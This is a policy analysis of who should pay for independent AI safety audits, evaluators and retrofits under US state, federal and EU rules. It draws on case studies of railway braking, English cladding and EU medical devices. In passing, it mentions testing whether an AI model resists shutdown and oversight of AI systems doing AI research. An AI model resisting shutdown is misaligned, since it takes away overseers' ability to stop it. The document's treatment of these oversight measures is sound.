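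Developers would apparently still pay, because the report also proposes a surcharge on the fees they pay to auditors. If the state chose the evaluators and developers paid them, California would have roughly the system Gujarat adopted in 2015, except that Gujarat also fixed the price. SB 813's "reasonable market rates" make sense when developers can choose among evaluators. An evaluator assigned by the state would have no competitor for the job, so the state would need a fee schedule or at least someone to settle disputes.

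The money from the surcharge would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers and others who can't afford their own. The surcharge wouldn't raise much. At METR's salaries, six embedded evaluators would cost between $2.6 million and $5.4 million a year in pay and overheads. If each of the five developers in the White House accord paid for a team of that size, a 10% surcharge (a hypothetical rate) would bring in between $1.3 million and $2.7 million a year. The surcharge would also add slightly more to the cost of a thorough audit than a quick one, and a developer whose evaluator was funded by donors would pay nothing. A charge on developers' revenue or computing would avoid both problems.

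The money would be better spent on supervision. The state would have to license the IVOs, read their unredacted findings and be ready to shut down a model at short notice. Wiblin adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers would report quarterly how they divide their computing, and that the state could cap the share used by AI systems doing AI research. This is far more work than keeping a registry of auditors, so the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million is probably much too low for the whole plan. Wiblin urges the Legislature to fund the agencies in the next budget because hiring will take time.

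Developers would pay for the shutdown systems, which would be retrofits for models already in use. According to Wiblin, each company would have to test its shutdown plan, and an independent evaluator would have to check it, including for the possibility that the model resists. An actual shutdown could cost much more than the preparations. Anthropic would lose about $126 million in sales for each day that all its models were offline, based on its second-quarter revenue. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and that the developer could ask a court to suspend the order.

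Money may also affect when any of this starts. Wiblin says an ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The Legislature could act sooner by passing an urgent bill with a two-thirds majority, or by holding a special session, in which case the law would take effect about three months after the session ended. Either way, the new duties could begin before the state had hired anyone to enforce them.

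### Illinois kept an audit duty that other states dropped

Illinois is the first state to require developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits don't begin until January 2028, to give developers time to prepare. So no American developer is legally required to have an outside audit yet.

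From then on, each large developer must retain an independent auditor every year and give it the materials it needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer picks the auditor. "Retain" usually means hire and pay, although a developer could presumably use a willing donor-funded evaluator.

Illinois bars an auditor and the AI developer it audits from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The ban can't sensibly cover the audit fee, or no paid auditor would qualify, but it clearly covers owning shares. A commercial partnership such as Accenture's with Anthropic is harder to classify, because Accenture earns money from selling Claude but might not own any part of Anthropic. California's law is clearer on both fees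 and partnerships. It expressly allows a reasonable fee and restricts business relationships as well as financial ones.

The audit may be cheap compared with frontier evaluations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes it as a check that companies comply with their own safety frameworks, which are their plans for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor might do that with interviews and internal records. Even if it took as much work as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, the cost would be trivial for a large developer.

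The arrangement also gives developers some control over their retrofit costs. If an auditor finds that a company hasn't kept a promise in its framework, the company can fix the problem or promise less next time. A developer that has promised expensive monitoring can fail an audit that a developer with vaguer commitments would pass. The developer must put a "high-level summary" of the audit on its website within 30 days, which limits this control a little because customers and journalists can compare what companies have promised.

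Two other states considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, would originally have required independent audits from 2030. The bill's author removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but NYU Stern reports that it was gone after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

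The cost of the audits probably doesn't fully explain this. Companies may have worried more about what auditors would find, or about having to show them trade secrets. Opponents could also reasonably ask who would do the audits, since there were even fewer qualified evaluators in 2025 than there are now.

New York kept a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The department usually covers its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises, so AI developers will probably pay for the office the same way. That would give New York a more reliable source of money for supervision than California has under SB 813, though the office will have no outside audits to supervise.

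### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, CAISI would license IVOs, and frontier developers would have to retain one for regular audits. These audits would go further than those in Illinois, because the IVO would also judge whether the developer's measures were good enough to deal with catastrophic risks. CAISI would get $100 million a year, ten times its 2026 appropriation. In return, the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, probably including Illinois's audit requirement.

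The two representatives introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It keeps the IVOs and places them under an Under Secretary in the Commerce Department. The bill would require each "very large" developer to retain a licensed IVO to continually assess its framework, governance and safeguards, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. By September the bill was still in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

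PolicyRisk's *HR9925* lists the thresholds, which look at a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

| Category | Revenue | AI development spending | Must retain an IVO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | No |
| Very large developer | $5 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

Anthropic would easily qualify as very large. The thresholds are high enough that every company required to pay for an IVO could afford one, but they also exempt a company that has spent, say, $9 billion on AI, even if its model is very capable. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

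The blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill provides for the office that would license the IVOs. It predicts that the office would have far fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the June draft, and would be "unprepared" and "underpowered". The licensing rules would be due within 180 days. An office that has to hire its first staff, write those rules and judge its first applicants in that time would be tempted to accept whatever qualifications evaluators already have.

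This weakness is worse in the FRONTIER Act than it would be in a law with no duty to hire anyone. IVOs would be competing for the business of only a handful of very large developers, so they would have good reason to soften their reports, and a weak office might not notice.

Transformer read the June draft as unable to force developers to follow an IVO's recommendations, but an aide to Trahan said the bill would require companies to do whatever the IVO considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. Under such a rule, the IVO would decide which retrofits were needed and the developer would have to pay for them. The developer would also have a much stronger reason to choose a lenient IVO, because retrofits can cost far more than evaluators do, so a lenient IVO could save it much more money than a cheap one. If an IVO's findings are going to be binding, someone other than the developer should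 choose the IVO.

California's AB 1405 is milder on repairs because it doesn't require the developer to make them. The auditor's report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each fault. The developer can use these descriptions to estimate the price of a retrofit.

The legislative framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would have access to unredacted risk reports and the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review. It couldn't have "a financial interest in the developer", but, as in Illinois, it's unclear whether fees count as such an interest. If the rule excludes only shareholders, Anthropic could go on paying Accenture. If it excludes anyone who depends on the developer's money, evaluators would need another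 source of income, such as the pooled or government funding that Anthropic favours in the long term.

### The European Union uses two systems

Under the EU's AI Act, who pays for an evaluation depends on what is being evaluated. For general-purpose models such as Claude and ChatGPT, the EU pays for any evaluation that the AI Office orders. Taxpayers fund this work because developers pay no supervisory fee like the one the Digital Services Act imposes on large platforms. The voluntary code of practice leaves developers to arrange any other evaluations.

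The act also created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. National authorities may have to pay a fee for the experts' help. The fee is reasonable for a large country, but a small one might hesitate to ask for help with an expensive case, even though a dangerous model could affect all its neighbours.

For "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices, the EU relies on its older method for checking products. Companies can check many of these systems themselves. When the law requires an outside assessment, a private organisation called a notified body usually does it. National authorities approve and monitor notified bodies, but the company generally chooses one and pays its fee, which is reduced for small companies in proportion to their size. This is very close to the IVO model and has the same weakness, because a company that expects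 trouble from one notified body can often go to another.

The EU therefore has the stronger arrangement where it matters most, because a frontier developer can neither choose the experts the AI Office sends nor lawfully turn them away. But the office's budget limits how many models it can test. It needs more public money for each additional model, whereas a developer-funded system grows automatically as more companies come under it.

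### The laws compared

The table covers the main laws and proposals. "Presumably" marks an inference from the wording or from how similar bodies work.

| Law or proposal | Is an outside evaluation required? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays the evaluator? | Who funds the supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | No | The company | The company, normally | Auditors' registration fees, with taxpayers covering any shortfall |
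| California SB 813 (enacted) | No | The company | The company, normally, at market rates | Taxpayers; the law provides no money |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Yes | Possibly the state | Developers, presumably | Not settled; a surcharge on audit fees would fund public computing |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The developer, presumably | Taxpayers, presumably |
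| New York RAISE Act (enacted) | No; negotiators removed it | Nobody | Nobody | Developers, presumably |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, for very large developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, presumably | Taxpayers, presumably, with no clear budget |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enacted) | When the AI Office decides | The AI Office | The EU | The EU |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (enacted) | For some systems | The company, from approved bodies | The company | National governments, mainly |

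## Do safety measures arrive late when nobody has settled who pays?

Uncertainty over who pays can delay safety measures, but it is seldom the only cause. In England, arguments over who should pay held up the replacement of dangerous cladding for years. American railways and European medical device makers knew fairly well that they would have to pay for new safety measures themselves, but still took years longer than planned, mostly because the technology was difficult or too few people could approve the work.

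### When it pays to wait

Suppose a retrofit costs its owner C. Waiting costs the owner D, which might include guards, higher insurance, fines or lost sales. There is also a chance p that somebody else, such as the government, will eventually pay for owners who haven't done the work yet. Then:

Cost of acting now = C

Expected cost of waiting = D + (1 − p) × C

Waiting is cheaper when p × C is greater than D.

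Suppose the retrofit costs $10 million, waiting costs $2 million, and there is a 30% chance that someone else will pay for the retrofit if the owner waits. Waiting then costs the owner $2 million plus 70% of $10 million, or $9 million on average, which is $1 million less than acting now. The owner will probably regret waiting, since there is a 70% chance of paying $12 million in total, but waiting is still the better choice on average. That changes if the chance of someone else paying falls below 20% or the cost of waiting rises above $3 million, with the other figures unchanged.

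| Situation | Acting now | Waiting (average) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who will pay | $10 million | $9 million | Wait |
| The law names the owner, and the owner believes it | $10 million | $12 million | Act |
| The law names the government, whenever the work happens | $0 | $2 million | Act |
| Nobody knows who will pay, but early movers will get the same repayment as everyone else | $7 million | $9 million | Act |
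| Nobody knows who will pay, but the owner is liable for $5 million of expected harm to others | $10 million | $14 million | Act |

Promising early movers any repayment that later movers get is especially useful to a legislature because it can make that promise before deciding whether the government will pay. The promise assures owners that starting today won't leave them worse off later.

The $5 million of harm would fall on people such as residents, passengers or patients. Waiting costs society $7 million in this example and saves nothing, since a rescue only changes who pays the $10 million bill. But an owner with no liability ignores the $5 million. Making the owner liable for just over a fifth of it would be enough to change the owner's decision.

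The model leaves out some other reasons to wait. An owner who puts off spending $10 million for a year saves $800,000 if borrowing costs 8%, even with no hope of a rescue. A chance that the government will drop or postpone the rule has much the same effect as p. Two companies may both wait because each expects the other to pay. An owner who can't raise the money will wait even if waiting is more expensive.

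### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control is a system of radios, trackside equipment and onboard computers that slows or stops a train when its crew fails to. Congress required it in October 2008, a month after a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Railways had until the end of 2015 to install it on main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous cargoes.

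The railways had little financial reason to hurry. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that the system would cost between $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring less than $0.7 billion in safety benefits. Federal law also capped passengers' claims from a single accident at $200 million, and claims from the Chatsworth accident used up the whole amount. Victims bore any losses above the cap, so the railways could leave those losses out of their calculations.

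By August 2013 most railways expected to miss the 2015 deadline, according to *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2015 the GAO found that about two-thirds of them, including the largest freight companies, needed another one to five years. Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension* reported that freight companies were warning Congress of crippling disruption if it kept to the date. That May, an Amtrak train had derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. Safety experts said the system would have prevented the accident. That autumn Congress nevertheless moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. The system was running on all the required track by the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline.

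Congress had imposed the duty on railways without paying for most of it, which affected freight and commuter lines differently. Freight companies had to use their own revenue and had little hope of a grant, so p was close to zero. Most commuter railways are public agencies that depend on government money as well as fares. Congress authorised $250 million in grants for rail safety technology but provided only $50 million. As the 2015 deadline approached, the commuter railways' trade association blamed "technology, spectrum, and funding" for the delay in a statement published by METRO Magazine. The association wanted an extension and federal money, and it got some of both. The money included a $967 million federal loan to New York's transit authority in 2015 and $199 million in grants two years later.

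If uncertain funding had been the main problem, freight companies should have finished first. Federal figures show that by mid-2018 positive train control was running on about two-thirds of the freight track that needed it and a quarter of the passenger track. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018) found that passenger railways were generally still at an early stage, such as installing equipment. Earlier that year GAO had warned that as many as two-thirds of the 29 commuter railways might not have left enough time for the remaining work.

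Counting railways instead of miles gives a different result. Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018) reported that, of the 40 railways, only eight, all commuter lines, expected to finish by the end of 2018 without an extension. A small commuter railway can complete its whole network while a freight company still has thousands of miles to go, so neither measure gives a clean comparison.

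The freight companies' own delay is better evidence, because they were not waiting for anyone else to pay. Their locomotives run on one another's tracks, so each company's equipment had to work with the others', and few suppliers made it. In 2013 the federal communications regulator also halted work on about 22,000 antenna poles for roughly a year over how to review their effects on historic and tribal sites. Uncertain funding probably slowed some commuter lines, but settling who paid would not have got the freight network ready by 2015.

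The railways may also have expected Congress to extend the deadline, because once most of them were late, enforcing it could have stopped much of the country's rail traffic. A company that had rushed to finish on time would then have spent its money years earlier than its competitors for no reward.

### Dangerous cladding in England

On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. Aluminium panels with a plastic core fuelled the fire, and panels of this kind were later found on hundreds of other tall buildings. Replacing unsafe cladding cost an average of around £25,000 a flat in blocks over 18 metres tall and £40,000 in lower ones, according to evidence cited in *Dangerous cladding* (2024), a report by the UK's National Audit Office.

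Most people who buy a flat in England get a long lease. A separate owner, the freeholder, is usually responsible for the building and can normally charge the leaseholders for repairs. The government first expected building owners to pay for new cladding. Many owners did nothing, and those that acted often passed the bill to leaseholders who couldn't afford it.

Leaseholders also paid much of the cost of waiting. In 2020 fire patrols cost a median of £137 a home each month. Average insurance premiums for buildings known to have flammable cladding rose by 187% between 2016 and 2021, and owners passed the increase on to leaseholders through service charges. In the model's terms, D was large, but whoever decided when to start work paid little of it.

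The National Audit Office's *Investigation into remediating dangerous cladding on high‑rise buildings* (2020) provides the best test of whether uncertainty about who would pay caused delay. It compared progress as of April 2020 on different types of building with Grenfell-style panels.

| Type of building | Number | Finished | Not started | Who was expected to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student accommodation | 54 | 67% | 11% | The owner, generally |
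| Social housing | 154 | 47% | 6% | The government, for most, from May 2018 |
| Hotels | 30 | 33% | 53% | The owner |
| Private flats | 208 | 13% | 63% | Disputed; a government fund from May 2019 |

Private flats, where the dispute over who should pay was worst, were furthest behind. Student blocks did best, though they had no dedicated government fund. Their owners could not pass the bill on to anyone, and risked losing tenants and upsetting universities. Builders may also have found it easier to work while students were away.

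Hotels fit the model less well. Their owners clearly had to pay, yet more than half of the hotels had not started work, and the owners of five said their cladding didn't need replacing. The ministry also knew of seven private rental blocks that couldn't get government money because they had no leaseholders. Only one had begun work by April 2020, compared with 37% of private flats. Seven buildings is a small sample, but an owner who has to pay may still be slow.

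The fund for social housing arrived a year before the one for private flats. Eleven months after their respective funds were announced, social landlords had finished 50 of 158 blocks (32%) and private owners had finished 28 of 208 (13%). So the extra year that private owners spent without a fund may account for a little under half of the gap between the two sectors in April 2020.

Other factors help explain the rest of the gap. Officials struggled to identify who was legally responsible for some private blocks, which can have an offshore investor, a managing agent and several layers of leases. The private fund also required forms from every leaseholder to satisfy state-aid law, while social landlords could certify parts of their own applications. The pandemic then paused work on up to 60% of sites in spring 2020, when the private fund had just begun to pay out.

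The fund for private blocks didn't prompt owners to act as soon as it was announced. The number of private blocks with no repair plan was 72 in May 2019 and 75 that December. It then fell to 43 in a month, just after the application deadline and a letter from the minister threatening enforcement. A deadline gives owners a reason to act that an open-ended fund doesn't, because they could lose all the money by waiting.

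The ministry forecast that without a fund, private owners would take until March 2030 to replace the panels as part of ordinary maintenance. With a fund, it expected the work to be finished by mid-2022. The work took longer than that, but the fund very probably sped it up.

Later funds gave owners a reason to delay work. The government offered £400 million in May 2018 and had promised £5.1 billion by February 2021, so those who doubted that its early refusals to pay would last were right. The £1 billion fund it announced in March 2020 for other kinds of cladding excluded work that had already begun, so only owners who had waited could apply.

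### England's 2022 law moved the argument

For years the government would not promise leaseholders full protection. It voted five times against an amendment that would have stopped owners from charging them, according to Inside Housing's *Minister says Building Safety Bill cannot resolve leaseholder costs issue*. The Building Safety Act, which became law in April 2022, protected most leaseholders in buildings over 11 metres from paying to replace cladding. Some may still have to pay up to £10,000 towards other fire-safety work for most flats, or £15,000 in London, but leaseholders of cheaper flats pay nothing (British Safety Council's *The Building Safety Bill offers some financial relief for leaseholders*).

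The act also let tribunals order companies to repair buildings or contribute to the cost, and 55 of the largest developers signed contracts to fix serious fire-safety faults in buildings they had built or refurbished. By March 2025 the housing ministry's central estimate for all the cladding work was £15.1 billion, with government programmes paying 59%. A levy on new housing, which began in October 2026 and is meant to raise £3.4 billion, will fund part of the government's share, according to Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Building Safety Act 2022* (2026). Some of the cost will therefore fall on builders who may have had nothing to do with the original cladding, and perhaps on the people who buy their homes.

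Disputes continued even when it was clear who should pay. Apps (2026) describes a typical one in *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?* The building's owner wants the developer to bring the building up to the regulations that applied when it was built. The developer insists that it need only remove the danger to life, which can be much cheaper. Each side hires a fire engineer, the engineers disagree because the official guidance depends on their judgement, and lawyers take over. More than 100 related cases, worth an estimated £1.2 billion, are before the London courts. The National Audit Office also found in 2024 that arguments between developers and freeholders over the scope of repairs were causing delays.

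These are still arguments about money, even when everyone accepts that the developer must pay, because the scope of the work determines the price.

The latest official figures show that the work is going slowly. The housing ministry's *Building Safety Remediation* (MHCLG, 2026) counted 4,697 buildings with unsafe cladding at the end of July 2026. Owners and developers had finished work on 39% of them, were working on another 15%, and had not started on 46%. On tall buildings with Grenfell-style panels, which got government attention first, the work was 93% complete. Developers had reported unsafe cladding on 1,833 buildings and had agreed in writing to pay, but they had finished work on only 31% of these and had not started on more than half. The 93% and 31% figures aren't directly comparable, because developers took on that duty several years after the first funds opened.

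By November the total had risen to 4,732 buildings, of which 1,878 were finished. Apps counted 45 completions in the latest quarter. At that rate the remaining 2,854 buildings would take about 16 years, not the roughly three decades Apps predicted. In an October press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), the government claimed more than 470 completions since December 2024, a pace that would finish the rest in about 11 years.

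Some owners haven't applied for money that is available. Inside Housing's *Up to 7,000 unsafe buildings have not applied for cladding safety scheme* reported a minister's statement in September 2024 that up to 7,000 buildings needing work had yet to apply for the government's main scheme. That maximum now looks much too high, since the ministry expects only another 1,100 to 2,600 buildings to join its programmes, but many owners clearly did stay away. The ministry thinks some feared that an inspection would uncover non-cladding faults, which its funds don't cover. Owners can therefore still have a reason to avoid inspections when funding covers only part of the repairs.

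Other causes of delay have nothing to do with who pays. Contractors and fire engineers are in short supply. Work on buildings over 18 metres needs the Building Safety Regulator's approval before it begins and again when it ends, and Apps puts each step at around 20 weeks. In 2026 the government's infrastructure watchdog downgraded its confidence in the cladding remediation programme to red, partly because of the regulator's limits and rising construction costs (Inside Housing's *Infrastructure watchdog downgrades confidence in cladding remediation programme*). Some social landlords are also short of money. Of nearly 2,000 social blocks with serious faults in their outside walls, 315 had no clear start date or faced a wait of at least ten years (Inside Housing's *Data shows 18% rise in social housing blocks facing decade-long wait*).

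In response, the government introduced a bill in October 2026 intended to separate repairs from the argument over their cost. Mondaq's *The Remediation Bill* says the 2022 act helped to identify who should ultimately pay but created no process to speed up the work. Under the bill, owners must assess their buildings and carry out the recommended repairs, and public bodies can step in if an owner repeatedly fails to act. Clarke Willmott's *The Building Safety (Remediation Of Unsafe Cladding Etc) Bill* (2026) says contractors and developers that have paid for repairs will be able to recover the money from cladding manufacturers more easily, but only after the work is done.

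The bill also penalises deliberate failure to act with fines of up to £500,000 and up to two years in prison. The National Audit Office's 2024 figures imply an average repair cost of about £1.6 million a building. Under the waiting model, an owner who risked only the maximum fine would still gain by waiting if the chance of somebody else paying for the repair was above 31%. The threat of prison may therefore matter more than the fine, at least for directors who believe prosecutors will use it.

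Gowling WLG's *Remediation Bill* (2026) points out that the bill omits the 2029 and 2031 deadlines that ministers had promised. Instead, the bill requires repairs "as soon as reasonably practicable", which creates a new ground for legal disputes. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Remediation Bill* (2026), a parliamentary committee is due to report on the bill by 8 December 2026, and the government expects the new powers to be available around mid-2027, ten years after the fire.

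### Europe's shortage of medical device assessors

The EU tightened its rules on medical devices in 2017, after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone despite yearly visits from a private assessor. Under the new regulation, most devices other than the simplest need approval from a notified body, the kind of private assessor that also checks some high-risk AI systems. Many also need better clinical evidence than before.

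More than 50 assessors had worked under the old rules. They had to qualify again under the stricter ones, which took much longer than the EU had planned. The first qualified in January 2019. About 20 had qualified when the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, and 36 had by the beginning of 2023.

Manufacturers could keep selling existing devices under their old certificates until May 2024 at the latest. Almost 23,000 of those certificates were due to expire by then, but by October 2022 manufacturers had filed only 8,120 applications under the new rules, and assessors had issued 1,990 certificates. A new certificate typically took 13 to 18 months, and the European Commission expected assessors to have issued only about 7,000 by the deadline. In March 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028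 for the rest.

Manufacturers knew they would pay, but they couldn't be sure how much. Each assessor sets its own fees. The regulation requires assessors to publish a list of their standard fees, but EU guidance on what the lists should contain came out only in January 2023, almost six years after the law. Even with a published hourly rate, a manufacturer can't predict the final bill, which depends on how many questions the assessor asks and how much new evidence it wants.

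A manufacturer also lost little by waiting, because its old certificate let it keep selling. Three-quarters of the old certificates were due to expire in the last five months before the deadline, which suggests that many companies had renewed them to last as long as the law allowed. This looks like the waiting model, except that manufacturers were waiting for a possible extension instead of a possible rescuer.

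When the Commission asked for more time, it put the delay down mainly to assessors' limited capacity and manufacturers' poor preparation, and much less to fees. Uncertain fees may have contributed to the poor preparation, but a company that hadn't applied might have been waiting for a price, for clinical data or for an available assessor, and the totals don't distinguish between these reasons. Higher fees could have led more firms to become assessors eventually, but they would still have had to pass the official checks and train specialists before approving anything.

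The extension was unfair to manufacturers that had already paid to meet the new standard, since their competitors got several more years under the old one. The EU limited this unfairness by giving the extra time only to manufacturers that applied to an assessor by May 2024 and signed a contract with one by that September. These conditions helped companies that were waiting for an assessment without rewarding those that had never applied for one.

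### Would an AI developer wait?

A frontier developer has little reason to expect anyone else to pay for most retrofits, because it usually controls the model that needs fixing and none of the AI laws described earlier offers to repay it. The waiting model therefore gives little reason to expect a developer to delay a new filter or better monitoring in the hope that someone else will pay. To improve security, Anthropic postponed training its next model, although nobody had offered to cover the cost.

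The cladding case is a closer match where several companies would have to share a fix. If a rule required stronger protection for model weights, the data-centre operator, the cloud provider and the developer might each expect the others to pay. If thieves then stole the weights, much of the harm would fall on people outside the three companies. Lawmakers could require one company to complete the work and let it recover the money afterwards, as England is now trying to do with cladding.

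The new duties to hire AI auditors resemble the medical device rules. Illinois will require audits from January 2028, in a field with few qualified evaluators. If developers can't find auditors in time, the state will have to either punish them for a shortage they didn't cause or postpone the requirement. California put off its auditor registration by two years before AB 1405 had passed. A state that has to postpone could copy the EU and give extra time only to developers that have already applied to an auditor.

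A small number of developers could also delay a rule together, as the railways did. A regulator could shut down one developer that missed a deadline, but would find it much harder to shut down all five that signed the White House accord, so each might see little point in being the first to finish.

None of the three cases gives a usable estimate of how long a dispute over who pays would delay a safety measure in AI. All three are well known partly because they went badly, and nobody has compared them with measures that arrived on time despite unclear funding. The comparisons within each case are more informative, but student blocks differ from private flats, and freight lines from commuter lines, in many ways besides who pays.

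Developers can also change an AI model much faster than builders can repair a building. Replacing cladding takes months, so a year of legal argument might double or triple the time until a building is safe. An engineer can change a model's settings in an afternoon, and the developer may replace the model within a year. A year-long dispute could therefore outlast the model, leaving people exposed to the fault for as long as it was in use.

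If a legislature thinks it might one day help developers pay for retrofits, it should announce now that any help will also cover work already done. The promise costs nothing unless the legislature does fund retrofits. Without that promise, a developer that hears talk of public money has a reason to leave a known fault unfixed until the rules for claiming the money are clear.

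## Could a shared fund or insurers pay instead?

A shared fund or insurers could pay, but probably only if a law required developers to take part. A developer that dislikes outside testing could refuse to pay into a voluntary fund, and few developers would choose to buy enough insurance to cover a major disaster. Insurers would have a financial reason to evaluate developers carefully, but that reason would be much weaker for catastrophes too large for them to pay for.

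### How a pooled fund would work

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that the leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund. Each would contribute, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so the fund would grow with the industry. At the time, the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million, and five would pay $50 million to $250 million in total. A team of six evaluators at each of five developers would cost $20 million to $72 million a year, on the estimates given earlier.

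Capital spending is an awkward measure for developers that rent their computers. Under a strict version of the rule, Google would pay into the fund for machines that Anthropic uses. Counting rented computing would fix this, and Anthropic would then pay about $11 million a year, or 0.05% of its computing bill.

The fund would choose the evaluators and pay them. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would set minimum qualifications, such as experience attacking models and good internal security, and keep a list of approved methods that could change with the technology. Evaluators would move to a different developer after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

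The initial money could come from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, which already has a small research fund. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the backers, along with several philanthropists. An outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund, and Koivula and Tlaie cite that as a precedent for independent management. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum has managed the fund itself since then. Managing its own fund may do little harm when the money goes to research grants, but it would be a serious conflict of interest if the money paid people to judge the forum's own members.

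In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks the government to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them, and suggests "a common industry fund" as one possible safeguard. The framework has no formula for dividing the cost, but its definition of which developers the rules should cover could also be used to decide who contributes. It would cover developers that trained models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

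Anthropic is more specific about how evaluators could be appointed. A government agency could rate them, partly on how rigorous their published reasoning is, and randomly assign the best ones to developers when the stakes are high. Each evaluator would publish a review saying whether the developer had redacted its risk report appropriately and whether the evaluator disagreed with the developer's risk estimate. The evaluator couldn't reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture or cost, but would otherwise be largely free to publish.

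Whoever runs the fund would also need to see the unredacted work, because they have to decide which evaluators to use again and can't judge that from a public review with the main evidence missing.

### The levy that funds America's audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, inspects and disciplines the auditors of American listed companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory levy on those companies. The levy for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which companies owe $280.3 million and brokers owe the rest (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*).

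The PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how it divides the companies' part:

Company's fee = total due from companies × (company's average market value ÷ combined average market value of all paying companies)

A company that made up 1% of the combined value would owe about $2.8 million this year. Ordinary companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing, and investment funds count at a tenth of their value. In the levy's early years, the 1,000 largest companies owed 87% of the total and almost two-thirds of companies owed $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*.

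Refusing to pay the levy is illegal, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* page. Listed companies also have a strong practical reason to pay, because they need a clean audit opinion on their accounts and, with a few exceptions, an auditor may not sign one while the fee is overdue.

The levy pays only for the regulator, and listed companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), a committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor and set its pay, and the company must supply the money. These directors may not take consulting fees from the company, even through a spouse or a law firm. An AI levy on this model would fund the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want, but Accenture could still collect its fee from Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie's fund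 would change much more, because it would pay the evaluators themselves.

AI developers could copy the audit committee with little change, because the White House accord already requires an independent board committee to receive the evaluator's reports. That committee could also hire the evaluator. Managers trying to release a model on time would then no longer make the choice, although the directors would still be choosing on behalf of the company's shareholders.

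A compulsory levy hasn't protected the PCAOB from politics. The SEC must approve its budget and levy every year, and the 2026 budget of $362.1 million was 9.4% smaller than the 2025 budget. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC has yet to clear. The White House budget office also applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though its money comes mainly from companies. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) puts the amount withheld this year at $20.6 million.

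### Splitting $100 million among four developers

Suppose four developers have to raise $100 million a year for evaluations. Together they earn $100 billion from AI and spend $50 billion on computing. These figures are invented.

| Developer | AI revenue | Computing | Pays, if split by revenue | Pays, if split by computing | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $15 billion | $50 million | $30 million | Computing |
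| B | $30 billion | $15 billion | $30 million | $30 million | Same |
| C | $15 billion | $10 billion | $15 million | $20 million | Revenue |
| D | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 million | $20 million | Revenue |

Developer A has many paying customers, so it would pay $20 million less if the fund based contributions on computing rather than revenue. Developer D is training large models before it has many customers, so it would pay four times as much.

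Computing probably tracks the evaluators' workload better, since D's newest model may need as much testing as A's. The rule is harder on D, which would pay 0.4% of its revenue while A paid 0.06%. But D's $20 million would be only 0.2% of the $10 billion it spends on computing. A bigger flaw is that a developer would pay less if it found a way to train equally dangerous models with half the computing.

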